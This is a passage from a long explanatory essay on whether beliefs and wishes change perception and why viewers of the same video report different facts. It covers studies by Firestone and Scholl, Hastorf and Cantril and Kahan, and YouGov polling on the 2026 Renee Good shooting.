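Firestone and Scholl counted more than 175 papers since 1995 that reported effects of beliefs, wishes, moods or actions on perception. They argue that none provides compelling evidence, because each is open to at least one of six "pitfalls". One is that researchers look for an effect where their theory predicts it but seldom check that it disappears where the theory predicts none.

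Firestone and Scholl based such a check on a mistake from art history. Some people explained El Greco's elongated figures by supposing that he had a severe astigmatism that stretched everything he saw. But he would then have seen his canvas stretched too, so a figure painted in normal proportions would have looked to him just like the person he was painting. The astigmatism therefore cannot explain the elongation.

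The same reasoning applies to a 2012 report that thinking about unethical acts makes the world look darker. In the original experiment, people recalled something ethical or unethical they had done and then rated the brightness of the room on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl repeated it with a scale made of grey patches. If guilt made everything look 10 per cent darker, a room with a brightness of 50 would look like 45. But a patch with a brightness of 50 would also look like 45, so it would still be the best match. The distortion would cancel out, and guilty people would choose the same patch as everyone else. They actually chose a darker one, so a general darkening of what they saw can't explain the effect.

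The test has the advantage of not relying on a failure to find an effect, which can always happen because a study was too small. But it assumes that the distortion affects the scale and the object equally. A defender of the original report could say that guilt dims a whole room but not small patches, though it is hard to think of a reason why it would. The test also doesn't show what causes the effect.

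Further experiments did reveal the cause of another effect. People holding a wide rod across their body judge a gap between two poles to be narrower, supposedly because the rod makes the gap harder to pass through. They still did so when they answered by having the experimenter adjust a second gap to match the first. The second gap should have looked narrower too, cancelling out the effect. Firestone recounts in *Précis of "Cognition does not affect perception"* that the effect disappeared when he told participants the rod was there to help them keep their balance, like a tightrope walker's pole. Participants who weren't told this had probably guessed that the rod was meant to influence their judgment and answered accordingly.

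### From the percept to the answer

Participants who guess the purpose of an experiment can change their answers to fit it, which psychologists call a demand effect. A well-known 1999 study found that people wearing a heavy backpack judged hills to be steeper. When Frank Durgin and colleagues told participants that the backpack was for carrying monitoring equipment, the effect went away. They also questioned people afterwards and found that only those who had guessed the hypothesis had shown the effect.

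People asked how something looks can also sincerely report a judgment instead. In one experiment, people estimated that a target was farther away after throwing a heavy ball at it than after throwing a light one. Another team then asked some people how far away the target looked, and others how far away they felt it was, taking everything into account. The ball's weight affected only the second group's answers.

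Sometimes the pictures differ in more than the researchers intended. Levin and Banaji reported in 2006 that a Black face looks darker than a White face of the same average brightness. Readers can see this effect in the published photographs, which is unusual for this field and made the finding influential. Firestone and Scholl blurred the two photographs until most observers thought the faces were of the same race. Those observers still judged the blurred Black face to be darker. Differences in shading are therefore enough to produce the effect, although Firestone and Scholl concede that race might still have contributed in the original pictures.

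An effect of memory can also be mistaken for an effect on perception. When researchers flashed words for about a twentieth of a second, people identified moral words such as "illegal" more accurately than words such as "limited". Firestone and Scholl got the same result with words about clothing, including "robe" and "slippers", so the effect apparently had nothing to do with morality. The moral words, unlike the comparison words, were related to one another, and a word is easier to recognise after a related one has brought it to mind.

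The remaining pitfall is attention. Golfers who putt well judge the hole to be larger, but the effect disappeared when researchers hid the hole during the stroke or made players putt past the blades of a moving windmill. Firestone and Scholl suspect that attention also explains the B and 13 result. A student hoping for a number might attend to the gap between the upright stroke and the curves, and the figure would then look more like a 13. They have no direct test of this, but other ambiguous figures offer some support. For example, the direction a Necker cube seems to face depends on which corner the viewer attends to.

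Firestone and Scholl's case is convincing for the studies that they or others reran with better controls. Extending it to the remaining studies relies on analogy, and a study that could have gone wrong in one of these ways may not have. Firestone goes further in his summary, saying that the six pitfalls account for every such effect ever reported, which a handful of retested cases can't establish.

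### What the critics answered

In one of the replies printed alongside Firestone and Scholl's review, Emily Balcetis and Shana Cole complained that the review set a lower standard for evidence against these effects than for evidence in favour. In one of Balcetis's earlier studies, people tossed a beanbag towards a gift card on the floor, and their throws fell short if the card was worth $25 but not if it was worth nothing, as though the valuable card looked closer. Firestone and Scholl cited a follow-up study that attributed this to people's throwing strategies. Balcetis and Cole pointed out that the follow-up never compared a valuable target with a worthless one, so it could not show what had caused the difference. They added that a cover story, such as the one about monitoring equipment, can itself create new expectations.

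They prefer measures for which participants can't easily guess the desired answer. In one study, people had to stand at a set distance from either chocolate or dog faeces. If chocolate looks closer than it is, people should stand farther away from it, whereas someone trying to please the experimenter would probably stand closer. This design deals well with demand effects, but it is less useful for ruling out effects of judgment or attention, because people might attend to chocolate and faeces differently.

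Gerald Clore and Dennis Proffitt, who defend the idea that hills look steeper to people who would find them harder to climb, cited studies that used no backpack, so participants had no strange object to make them suspicious. People with more body fat judged stairs to be steeper, and their judgments changed as their body fat did. But body fat is neither a belief nor a wish, and people who find stairs exhausting might judge them to be steeper without seeing them differently.

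The philosopher Ned Block thinks that thought can certainly affect perception, but that this matters less than it seems. His example is a puzzle in which twelve dots appear briefly in a grid of 25 squares, then twelve others, and the player has to find the one square that had no dot. When at least a second and a half separated the two sets, people could form a mental image of the first set and lay it over the second, and they remembered more than 90 per cent of the earlier dots. Block accepts this as a direct effect of thought on what people experience. But because mental imagery is slow and takes effort, he suggests that psychologists could define perception to exclude it, so part of the dispute is about how to define perception. Such an effect also seems unlikely to mislead anyone in a meeting, since people who form an image on purpose usually know they are doing it.

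Other critics objected to how Firestone and Scholl treat attention. In their review, attending to part of a scene is much like turning one's head, because it changes the visual system's input but not how the system processes it. Diane Beck and John Clevenger replied that the effects of attention extend much further into the brain. When people watch film clips and look for either humans or vehicles, cells throughout the visual cortex become more responsive to whatever they are looking for.

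Andy Clark, another philosopher, made a similar point from predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its predictions. The brain gives an error more weight when it takes that signal to be more precise, which is why the pedestrian relied more on the senses in daylight than at dusk. On Clark's view, attention adjusts these weights at every stage of processing. Someone who decides to look for her keys on a crowded desk may change how her brain processes the whole scene, as well as where she looks.

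Firestone and Scholl allow that attention may sometimes work like this, and they say the pitfall applies only to simpler cases. If Clark is right, though, those cases may be rare, and it is harder to say that attention changes only the input. But he expects much of the knowledge involved to be unconscious estimates of how reliable a signal is. Under his theory, Anna's opinion of the manager could affect how the voice sounds, but it doesn't have to.

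### A wish for faces

In 2019 a team of psychologists published an experiment to separate a wish's effect on what people see from its effect on what they answer. Thirty people lay in a brain scanner and looked at pictures that blended a face with a scene. They earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which of the two was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents that it would contain more face, or more scene, and the participant won or lost the same amount. The outcome of the bet depended only on the picture, not on the participant's answer, so participants could only lose money by letting the bet influence them.

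The bet still influenced participants, who were more likely to report a scene when their teammate had bet on one. Reading the word "scene" could have caused this by itself, so in other rounds an opponent placed the bets and participants gained when the opponent lost. In those rounds, they were less likely to report what the word they had just read described. Participants with a stronger bias tended to earn less (a correlation of −0.49), so they were probably not adjusting their answers to make money.

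The team analysed the answers with a drift diffusion model, which treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total starts between two limits, one for "face" and one for "scene", and the person gives the answer whose limit the total reaches first. A wish could move the starting point closer to one limit, so the person needs less evidence for that answer. It could also make the evidence for one answer build up faster. A shifted starting point mostly affects quick answers, while a faster build-up also affects slow ones, so response times help distinguish the two. The team counted a shifted starting point as a bias in responding and a faster build-up as a bias in perceiving.

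The model fitted best when it included both a shifted start and a faster build-up. On a measure of fit where lower scores are better, it scored 12,735 with no bias, 12,619 with only the shifted start, 12,546 with only the faster build-up and 12,535 with both. Most of the improvement came from the build-up. The brain scans also supported separating the two biases. The response bias was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in reward, while the perceptual bias was associated with activity typical of seeing faces or scenes in the visual areas that respond to them.

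Leong and colleagues then ran a similar experiment to test whether the perceptual bias depends on the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion. A review, *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, concludes that motivation biases perception and action through distinct neural systems, including the amygdala.

This is better evidence than the reports of the four students who saw a seal. Wishes seem to affect how people gather evidence as well as which answer they choose. It is still unclear whether the effect is direct. The 2019 team suggested that a wish might work by drawing attention to the features of a face or a scene, which Firestone and Scholl would not count as a direct effect on what people see. The visual cortex is also active when people imagine things, and someone hoping for a face may well be picturing one.

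### The gorilla and the red line

Attention affects what people notice, whether or not it counts as cognitive penetration. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a film of a basketball game and counted the passes made by the players in white. A woman in a gorilla suit walked through the game and was in view for about five seconds. Roughly half of the viewers said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and many have taken it to show that people have no awareness at all of things they do not attend to.

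That conclusion relies on people's answers to a question such as "Did you notice anything unusual?", but people who did notice something may say no because they are unsure what they saw, or worry that a yes would suggest they had neglected the counting. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, tested this with 25,000 people, each shown an unexpected object only once. In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth round a red line appeared off to one side. About 29 per cent said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then said there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of those who had denied noticing anything, 63.6 per cent chose the correct side, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

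A score of 63.6 per cent could mean that about 27 per cent of these people knew the side and the rest guessed, or that nearly all of them had a faint impression. Each person answered only once, so the result applies to the group and can't show which of these was the case.

Nartker and colleagues also put the question to people who were shown no extra line. In one experiment, 7 per cent of these people said they had noticed something, while 29 per cent of those shown a line said they had not. If people were equally ready to say yes and no, the two mistakes should be about equally common. They were evidently cautious about saying yes, so the usual question makes people seem blinder than they are.

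This does not prove that the people who said no were aware of the line, since the brain can use information that never becomes conscious. A reviewer, in comments published with Nartker and colleagues' paper, called its conclusion "modest but important" and stressed how the way people are questioned affects what they report. People might also see something and promptly forget it. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, asks whether inattentional blindness is a form of blindness or of amnesia. In any case, many viewers could not say that they had seen a gorilla, and they would have given an honest but incomplete account of the game.

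### Where Anna's interpretation could come in

If Firestone and Scholl are right, Anna and Ben probably heard much the same voice, provided they were listening in the same way. Anna's history with the manager would have influenced what she concluded or remembered. She might still sincerely describe the voice as sharp, just as people who threw the heavy ball sincerely thought the target was farther away. If she and Ben could set aside their interpretations, they might discover that they had heard much the same thing.

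If wishes do directly change what people perceive, they may have no such common ground. A recording would not settle the disagreement, because Anna could play it back and hear the same sharpness.

Attention would cause a different problem. Ben may have been looking at the clock when the manager glanced at Tom, and missed the expression that Anna thinks gave the manager away. He might see it at once if someone replayed the moment and told him where to look, but he would first have to believe he had missed something.

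Naive realism is possible in all of these cases, because it requires only that people do not notice their own interpretation, whenever it occurs. The experiments are better evidence about whether people notice it than about cognitive penetration. None of the students in Balcetis and Dunning's second study realised that the drawing could be either a horse or a seal, and the student who saw the three of spades 44 times had no idea that it was a heart. People do sometimes notice, as did the 15 students who recognised that the B could also be a 13. But someone who has noticed only one possibility will usually take it for what was there, whether a wish changed what they saw or only what they concluded from it.

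## Why viewers of the same recording report different facts

Many people would expect a film of Anna and Ben's meeting to end the argument. Neal Feigenson, a law professor quoted in Scientific American's *Video evidence and eyewitness accounts*, calls this trust in video "naive realism."

But Anna and Ben could notice different things in the film, classify the same gesture differently or apply different standards to it. Researchers who study how people view recordings often ask questions that mix these, such as whether a player committed a foul.

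### A football game in 1951

On 23 November 1951, Princeton played Dartmouth College at American football. Princeton had won all its games that season, and its star, Dick Kazmaier, had just been on the cover of *Time*. He left the game with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later left with a broken leg. Princeton won. Its student newspaper accused Dartmouth of trying to cripple Kazmaier, and Dartmouth's newspaper answered that Princeton was complaining only because its idol had been hurt.

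Hastorf and Cantril (1954), in *They Saw a Game*, gave a questionnaire to 163 Dartmouth and 161 Princeton students a week after the game. Of the Princeton students, 86 per cent said Dartmouth had started the rough play. Only 36 per cent of the Dartmouth students agreed, and 53 per cent said both teams had. Later, 48 students at Dartmouth and 49 at Princeton watched the same film of the game. They marked every infraction of the rules they saw and rated it mild or flagrant. These are the average numbers they marked:

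| | Against Dartmouth's team | Against Princeton's team |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The two groups counted almost the same number of infractions by Princeton, so they disagreed only about Dartmouth. That disagreement extended to serious fouls. Princeton students rated about two-thirds of the Dartmouth infractions they counted as flagrant, or six or seven, while Dartmouth students rated about half of theirs as flagrant, or about two.

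One Dartmouth alumnus in the Midwest watched the film and couldn't find the infractions he had heard about. He apparently didn't consider that Princeton students had watched the same film and counted the infractions differently. He telegraphed the college that an important part seemed to have been cut and asked for the missing piece by airmail.

Hastorf and Cantril's results don't require their conclusion that there is no such thing as a game existing "out there" for people to observe. For example, Princeton's alumni magazine said that the tackle that injured Kazmaier came well after he had thrown the ball, and that claim is either true or false however spectators interpreted the tackle.

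Boon and Davies (1996), in *Extra-stimulus influences on eyewitness perception and recall*, note that the study is widely cited as evidence that witnesses distort events without realising it. Its design can't show that, because the students had chosen their colleges and read different newspapers, and the Princeton group watched the film about a month after the Dartmouth group. Students who had been at the game answered the questionnaire much like those who had not, so opinion on campus may have influenced their answers more than what they had seen.

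No neutral group watched the film, so it is also unclear which students were closer to the truth. The officials penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to the ratio of fouls the Princeton students reported. But yardage depends on the type of foul as well as the number, and officials make mistakes too.

Hastorf and Cantril also reported only totals, not which plays each student marked. A Dartmouth student who marked four infractions may have missed a late tackle, seen it and thought it legal, or known it was illegal and left it out from loyalty. But the questionnaire answers suggest that noticing was only part of the difference. Students were offered the descriptions "clean and fair" and "rough and dirty", but 39 per cent of Dartmouth students wrote in "rough and fair", compared with only 3 per cent of Princeton students. Those Dartmouth students accepted that the game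 was rough but did not think that made it dirty.

### One film, two protests

An experimenter can avoid some of these problems by showing everyone the same film and changing only what they believe it shows. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2012) did this in *They Saw a Protest*, using a film of a political demonstration. About 200 American adults played jurors in a lawsuit, Dan Kahan explains on the blog of his research group, the Cultural Cognition Project. The protesters were suing the police for breaking up their demonstration. The police said the protesters had threatened people and blocked their way into a building, while the protesters said they had only been expressing their views.

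The jurors had to apply a law that forbids people to intentionally obstruct, intimidate or threaten anyone trying to enter or leave, according to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The researchers told half the jurors that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside an abortion clinic. They told the other half that the protesters were students outside a military recruitment centre, protesting against the ban on openly gay people in the armed forces.

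The Cultural Cognition Project team had trouble finding a suitable film because people at the two kinds of protest tend to look different. They eventually took scenes from 90 minutes of footage shot when the Westboro Baptist Church, which preaches against gay people, came to Cambridge, Massachusetts, and drew large numbers of counter-demonstrators. Before the experiment, the team checked with judges and lawyers that viewers would believe either description.

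Two scales measured the jurors' values. One ran from hierarchical (favouring clear ranks and respect for authority) to egalitarian. The other ran from individualist (people should look after themselves) to communitarian (society should look after them). Hierarchical communitarians said the protesters were blocking the recruitment centre but not the abortion clinic. Egalitarian individualists said the reverse.

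A passage from the paper, quoted on the discussion site Hacker News, gives percentages for the other two groups. Among hierarchical individualists, 62 per cent saw blocking at the clinic and 83 per cent at the recruitment centre. Among egalitarian communitarians, the figures were 56 and 35 per cent. These percentages are imprecise because the groups were small. If the 200 people were divided equally among the four outlooks and two descriptions, each group had about 25 people.

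The experiment provides much better evidence than the football study that people's loyalties affect what they report. Jurors with the same values gave different answers when they heard a different description, so the cause can't simply be that some people call every noisy crowd obstructive. But the experiment doesn't show how the description changed their answers. A juror who thinks that protesters of one kind often block doors might reasonably interpret an unclear shot that way, just as a viewer of the dress relies on a prior assumption about the light. Another juror may have noticed the same movements but thought "blocking" was too strong a word for a crowd people could walk around. Others may have said whatever helped their side.

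Kahan compares the experiment with Hastorf and Cantril's, but he mistakenly says their students judged whether the referee's calls were correct. The students picked out the infractions themselves, so they could have overlooked some, whereas a call would have directed everyone's attention to the same incident.

### A police chase at the Supreme Court

Late on 29 March 2001, police near Atlanta recorded Victor Harris driving at 73 mph in a 55 mph zone. He refused to stop, and they chased him for about nine miles until an officer, Timothy Scott, deliberately rammed the back of his car. The crash left Harris paralysed from the neck down. He sued Scott for using excessive force, and the lower courts let the case go ahead. In 2007 the Supreme Court reversed their decision by eight votes to one, holding that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's account after watching the video from the police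 cars.

At the hearing, Justice Stephen Breyer described Harris swerving around oncoming cars and going through a red light. When Harris's lawyer said he hadn't seen that, Breyer replied, "You didn't see that?" Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, said the Court was happy "to allow the videotape to speak for itself", and the Court put the video on its website. Justice John Paul Stevens watched the same video and wrote in dissent that it supported the lower courts.

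Kahan, Hoffman and Braman (2009), in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?*, gave about 1,350 American adults a list of facts that both sides in the case accepted, then showed them six minutes of the chase. About 75 per cent agreed that the danger Harris posed had justified the ramming, and 74 per cent thought he was more at fault than the police. But 45 per cent thought the chase had not been worth the danger to the public, and that the police should have arrested him later.

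Participants rated most of the statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). Some average ratings were:

| | Democrats | Republicans | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris put the public at great risk of death | 4.85 | 5.14 | 4.42 | 5.03 |
| The danger justified ending the chase as Scott did | 4.07 | 4.82 | 3.51 | 4.55 |
| The chase was not worth the danger | 3.55 | 2.70 | 3.87 | 3.04 |

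Democrats and Republicans were 0.29 points apart on how dangerous Harris's driving was, but 0.75 apart on whether the danger justified the ramming and 0.85 apart on whether the chase was worth it. Black and white participants also differed least about the danger to the public. This suggests that people agreed more about what was happening on the road than about what the police should have done. The comparison isn't perfect, because ratings near the top of a scale have less room to differ. Also, "great risk of death" isn't a plain description of what is on the film, and participants weren't asked for one, such as how many cars Harris nearly hit.

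To see how several characteristics combine, Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to predict the answers of imaginary jurors. "Ron" is a rich, conservative white businessman from Arizona with strongly hierarchical and individualist values. "Linda" is a liberal Black social worker from Philadelphia with strongly egalitarian and communitarian ones. The model predicted that about 87 per cent of people like Ron would think the ramming justified, compared with about 36 per cent of people like Linda. It also predicted that about two-thirds of people like Linda would still agree that Harris had put the public at great risk of death.

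Ron and Linda are extreme cases. Across the whole sample, participants' party, race, values and other characteristics together explained only 4 to 14 per cent of the variation in their answers, depending on the question. Stevens had suggested that people who learned to drive on dark two-lane roads would find Harris's overtaking less frightening than would people used to wide, well-lit highways. But older participants did not rate the driving as any less dangerous, though they were less inclined to think the chase had been worthwhile.

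Not everyone had seen the same images. The copy on the Court's website was in black and white and full of indistinct flashes. The colour version used in the study showed that some of the flashes were street signs and the headlights of cars that had already pulled over. Someone watching the website copy could easily have mistaken a parked car for one that Harris was about to hit.

Kahan and colleagues argue that the Court should not have called the minority's view unreasonable, because the people who held it shared experiences and values. They don't claim that Harris should have won, or that their survey predicts a verdict, since real jurors hear more evidence and discuss it. A survey can show that people disagree about a tape, but not that both sides have an equally good case. Still, this survey undermines Scalia's idea that the tape needed no interpretation.

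### Where viewers look

Unlike these studies, a 2014 study by Yael Granot, Emily Balcetis and colleagues measured what people were looking at. It used videos in which it was unclear whether a police officer had behaved wrongly. Viewers, some of whom identified strongly with the police, watched a video and then said how severely the officer should be punished, as described in Pacific Standard's *Let's Watch the Video—and Confirm Our Prejudices*.

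Among viewers who kept their eyes on the officer, those who identified with him wanted a lighter punishment than those who did not. Viewers whose gaze wandered around the screen showed no such difference. A second experiment, with 139 people and a different video, gave the same result.

This result is surprising, because people who watch the officer closely should have better evidence about what he did. Perhaps they miss what the other person was doing, and rely on their opinion of the police to decide whether the officer had a reason to use force. But the viewers in these two experiments apparently chose where to look, so whatever made some of them stare at the officer may also be why their opinions influenced their judgments more.

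A third experiment used a filmed fight between two actors. Yale Daily News' *Video evidence not immune from bias* (2014) reports that the researchers used fake personality tests to randomly assign viewers to one actor's side. Viewers who identified strongly with their side were less accurate in recalling what the other side's actor had done. The researchers suspected that these viewers had paid him too little attention. In the earlier experiments, by contrast, bias was associated with looking more at the person being judged. The three experiments therefore don't establish a simple rule that watching someone more closely makes people judge him more fairly. The third does suggest that a loyalty only minutes old can affect what people remember from a film, even when it doesn't come from past experience with the police.

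The camera also affects what viewers notice. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) reports eight experiments in which people judged actions to be less intentional when they saw them on body-camera footage rather than dashboard-camera footage. This was partly because the person wearing the camera, whose actions they were judging, is less visible in body-camera footage. Scientific American also describes a 2016 study in which people thought a gunman acted more intentionally when they saw the shooting in slow motion. Two people who have seen video of the same event may therefore disagree partly because they saw it from different cameras or at different speeds.

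### The shooting of Renee Good

On 7 January 2026, Jonathan Ross, an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis. The shooting happened during a surge in immigration enforcement in Minnesota (MPR News, *The fatal shooting of Renee Macklin Good*, 2026). Videos of the encounter spread widely, and people disagreed about whether the car had touched an agent, whether Good had been trying to run him over, and whether the shooting was justified.

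Minnesota prosecutors investigated, but for months federal officials withheld evidence from them. On 13 July, the county attorney announced that federal officials had handed over hard drives containing that evidence (Wermus, 2026, *Metro Surge shootings*). On 1 October, Good's family sued the US government and several immigration officials for wrongful death (Scripps News, 2026, *Renee Good's family sues US government, immigration officials over her killing*). Neither the handover nor the lawsuit establishes what the car did or what Good intended, so it would be a mistake to treat either party's answers in the polls as the correct ones.

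YouGov (2026) polled Americans for *The Economist* between 16 and 19 January. By then, 73 per cent said they had seen video of the shooting, including 78 per cent of Democrats and 71 per cent of Republicans. The percentages who agreed with various statements were:

| | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good's car made contact with an ICE agent | 37% | 13% | 67% |
| She was trying to run over an agent | 25% | 3% | 53% |
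| She threatened the agents | 29% | 3% | 61% |
| She obeyed the agents' orders | 15% | 25% | 4% |
| ICE acted unprofessionally | 53% | 90% | 17% |

The widest gap, 73 points, is again on a question that asks for an evaluation. The 54-point gap on whether the car touched an agent is more surprising, because that question is about a physical event. Values have no obvious bearing on the answer, and people of both parties could look for it in the same videos.

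Even so, the answers are not a record of what people saw, because respondents had to say what had happened and could rely on news reports, politicians or friends as well as the videos. About a quarter had not seen any video. Others may have seen clips from different angles, with captions that influenced what they looked for. Some may also have given the answer that supported their party without believing it.

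### Offering the videos to half the sample

To find out what difference watching makes, YouGov offered two short videos of the encounter to a random half of its respondents before asking about it. Of these people, 90 per cent agreed to watch. YouGov then compared those who were shown the videos with the half who had not been offered them:

| | Shown the videos | Not offered them |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans who said the shooting was not justified | 24% | 16% |
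| Republicans who said Good did not threaten agents | 24% | 9% |
| Republicans who said she was not trying to run over an agent | 23% | 14% |
| Democrats who said she did not follow orders | 47% | 27% |
| Independents who said the shooting was not justified | 64% | 53% |
| Independents who said she did not follow orders | 65% | 45% |

Watching the videos made members of each party more likely to accept a claim that suited the other party. More Republicans said that Good had not threatened anyone, and more Democrats said that she had not followed orders. The gap between the parties shrank slightly, but they remained far from agreement. Most Republicans who had just watched the videos still did not say that the shooting was unjustified.

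The comparison is not quite fair, because the group that watched the videos leaves out people who declined, while the half who were not offered them must include people who would have declined. If people who decline tend to hold different views, the two groups would differ even if the videos had no effect. YouGov warns that this may slightly exaggerate the change among Democrats. Among Democrats who had already seen video of the shooting, the figures for not following orders were 44 and 32 per cent, a difference of 12 points instead of 20.

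Among Republicans, the bias from refusals can't explain the whole difference between those who watched the videos and those who weren't offered them. Out of every 100 who were offered the videos, 93 agreed to watch, and about 22 of those 93 (24 per cent) said the shooting was not justified. Even if all seven who declined thought it was justified, about 22 out of 100 would still have said it was not, compared with 16 out of 100 among those not offered the videos.

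A bigger worry is that the gap arose by chance. YouGov doesn't say how many Republicans were in each group. If there were 250, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.6 points, and a gap of eight points could occasionally appear even if the true effect were close to zero. The other answers also moved in the expected direction, which makes a fluke less likely, though they aren't independent evidence because the same people gave them.

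Simply comparing Republicans who had and had not seen video of the shooting on their own would have led to a different conclusion, because watching it would have seemed to make them more likely to defend the shooting. Among Republicans not offered the videos in the survey, 16 per cent said the shooting was unjustified, but only 11 per cent of those who had already seen video of it said so. If 71 per cent of the Republicans not offered the videos had already seen video, as in the whole Republican sample, then roughly 28 per cent of those who had not seen any must have said the shooting was unjustified.

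The most likely explanation is that people who had seen the shooting on their own already differed from those who hadn't. Strong partisans probably follow political news more closely, so they would have been more likely both to come across the videos and to side with ICE. Many may have seen the videos with commentary defending the agent. In the random test, YouGov decided who would be offered the videos, so the two halves should have started out alike in their politics and in what they had already watched.

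Republicans who had already seen video of the shooting also answered differently if they saw it again. Of those shown the videos in the survey, 24 per cent said the shooting was not justified, compared with 11 per cent of those not offered them. Those who saw it again may have watched more carefully, seen a better angle, or had no one telling them this time what the video showed. We can't tell from the survey which of these happened, or rule out that some people guessed what YouGov was testing.

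### Noticing, classifying and judging

Researchers could explain such disagreements more easily if they questioned viewers in stages. To find out what people noticed, a researcher could stop the film and ask where the agent was standing when the car began to move. Someone who had not noticed might change her answer after a replay. Recall is an imperfect measure of noticing, because people forget things and fill in gaps, but it is a better one than asking whether a driver "threatened" someone.

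Viewers can agree about every movement and still classify it differently. The surroundings may influence which word they choose. In *How Police Behavior Shapes Perceptions of Protests* (2025), a survey experiment, observers were more likely to describe protesters as violent when the police turned out in force. Some of them may have thought the police had reason to expect trouble. A researcher could test for differences in classification by defining the term, for example by asking whether anyone had to stop or turn back instead of whether the protesters "blocked" the entrance. If the disagreement then disappeared, it would have been mainly about the word.

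Hypothetical questions can show whether people are applying different standards. A pollster could ask supporters and critics of the shooting whether it would be justified if the car had touched the agent, and if it had not. Someone who called the shooting unjustified in both cases would not be basing that judgment on whether the car made contact. Some people may also apply a legal standard and others a moral one. One viewer might say that the law allowed the agent to shoot, and another that he should not have, without contradicting each other.

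YouGov's figures show that some people separate what Good did from whether the shooting was justified. Among independents who watched the videos, 65 per cent said Good had not followed orders and 64 per cent said the shooting was not justified. These add up to 129 per cent, so at least 29 per cent must have said both. They already believe she disobeyed the agents, so proving it would not change their minds about the shooting.

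## Whether people believe the partisan facts they report

A poll respondent may do what Ben does when he defends the manager out of loyalty while privately thinking she was unfair. Political scientists call it expressive responding when people show support for their side by giving survey answers they don't believe. If it is common, polls can show the parties' supporters far apart on the facts even when they believe much the same things. Naive realism would then have less disagreement to explain, because a person who knows his answer is false isn't mistaking an interpretation for a fact.

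People often answer factual questions in ways that suit their party. American unemployment fell from 7.1 per cent in 1980 to 5.5 per cent in 1988, Ronald Reagan's last full year as president. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) cites a 1988 survey in which more than 80 per cent of strong Republicans said unemployment had improved, but only about 30 per cent of strong Democrats did. Many Democrats may not have noticed the improvement, or they may have known about it but not wanted to give a Republican president credit.

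### Two inauguration crowds

To catch people giving answers they don't believe, a researcher needs a question whose answer is obvious to everyone. On Donald Trump's first full day as president in January 2017, his press secretary claimed that the inauguration had drawn the largest audience ever, though photographs plainly showed a smaller crowd than Barack Obama's in 2009. Schaffner and Luks (2017), in *This is what Trump voters said when asked to compare his inauguration*, describe how they showed both photographs to 1,388 American adults over the next two days. They asked half of them which photograph came from which inauguration, and the other half simply which one had more people in it. These are the percentages who answered wrongly:

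| | Trump voters | Clinton voters | Non-voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which photograph is from which inauguration? | 41% | 8% | 21% |
| Which photograph has more people? | 15% | 2% | 3% |

People could get the first question wrong in good faith. A Trump voter who had never seen the photographs might well have assumed that the fuller one was Trump's. To answer the second question, people only had to look at the photographs, which were probably too clear for wishes to change what they saw. Among other people, 2 or 3 per cent also chose the wrong photograph, presumably through carelessness. Allowing for similar carelessness among Trump voters, about 12 per cent of them probably gave an answer they knew to be false.

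That figure may not apply to other questions. Someone who wouldn't deny what is in a photograph might still give a slanted answer about unemployment, where the falsehood is less obvious. On the other hand, the survey took place during a public argument about this crowd, which gave Trump's supporters an unusually strong reason to take his side. Ross and Levy (2023), in *Expressive responding in support of Donald Trump*, repeated the study more than two years after the inauguration and found the same pattern, but a smaller effect. Neither study can show whether Democrats are as willing to give false answers, because choosing the wrong photograph would not have helped their side.

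Researchers can also check survey answers against official records. After Republican politicians attacked postal voting in 2020, a sizeable share of Florida Republicans whose records showed they usually voted by post said in a survey that they usually voted in person. Some may have misremembered, but it would be odd for so many to misremember in the direction that suited their party.

### Paying for correct answers

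Few political facts are visible in a photograph, so researchers more often give people a reason to be accurate, usually money. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, reasoned that people may enjoy praising their party, but less so when it costs them a payment. They ran two experiments that offered small payments for correct answers, and the second also paid people for admitting they didn't know. The payments sharply reduced the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They concluded that the gulf in beliefs "may be more illusory than real".

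Paying people to answer "don't know" matters because otherwise a person with no idea of the answer loses nothing by choosing the one that flatters his party. Bullock and colleagues found that Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. Some of the original gap therefore came from people who had no belief to misreport.

Prior and colleagues ran two nationally representative surveys, in 2004 and 2008, while George W. Bush was president. They asked respondents to estimate figures such as the unemployment rate, the federal debt and the price of petrol, and offered some of them $1 (in 2004) or $2 (in 2008) for each correct answer. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that favoured the respondent's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in the opposite direction. For a Republican, underestimating unemployment was a favourable mistake.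 If people were merely ignorant, the two kinds of mistake should roughly cancel out.

| | Flattering mistakes | Unflattering mistakes | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment | 39.6% | 28.1% | 11.5 points |
| Payment | 34.8% | 28.7% | 6.1 points |

Payment removed 5.4 of the 11.5 points of bias, or almost half. The standard error is 2.6 points, so the true reduction could be anything from almost none of the bias to nearly all of it. The average reduction across 23 tests of payment in American surveys is about a third, which is a safer figure to use.

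In 2008 some respondents received no money but read a message saying it was "really important" to answer as accurately as they could. Bias was 9.9 points with neither payment nor the message, 3.8 with payment and 3.4 with the message. Surprisingly, the message worked as well as payment, even though respondents determined to favor their party could have ignored it without losing money. Many of the biased answers may have been careless rather than deliberately false. In other studies, though, requests for honesty or accuracy have usually had only a small effect.

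Money and the message both seemed about half as effective when the questions mentioned Bush by name, although a drop of that size could have been due to chance.

### What a payment changes

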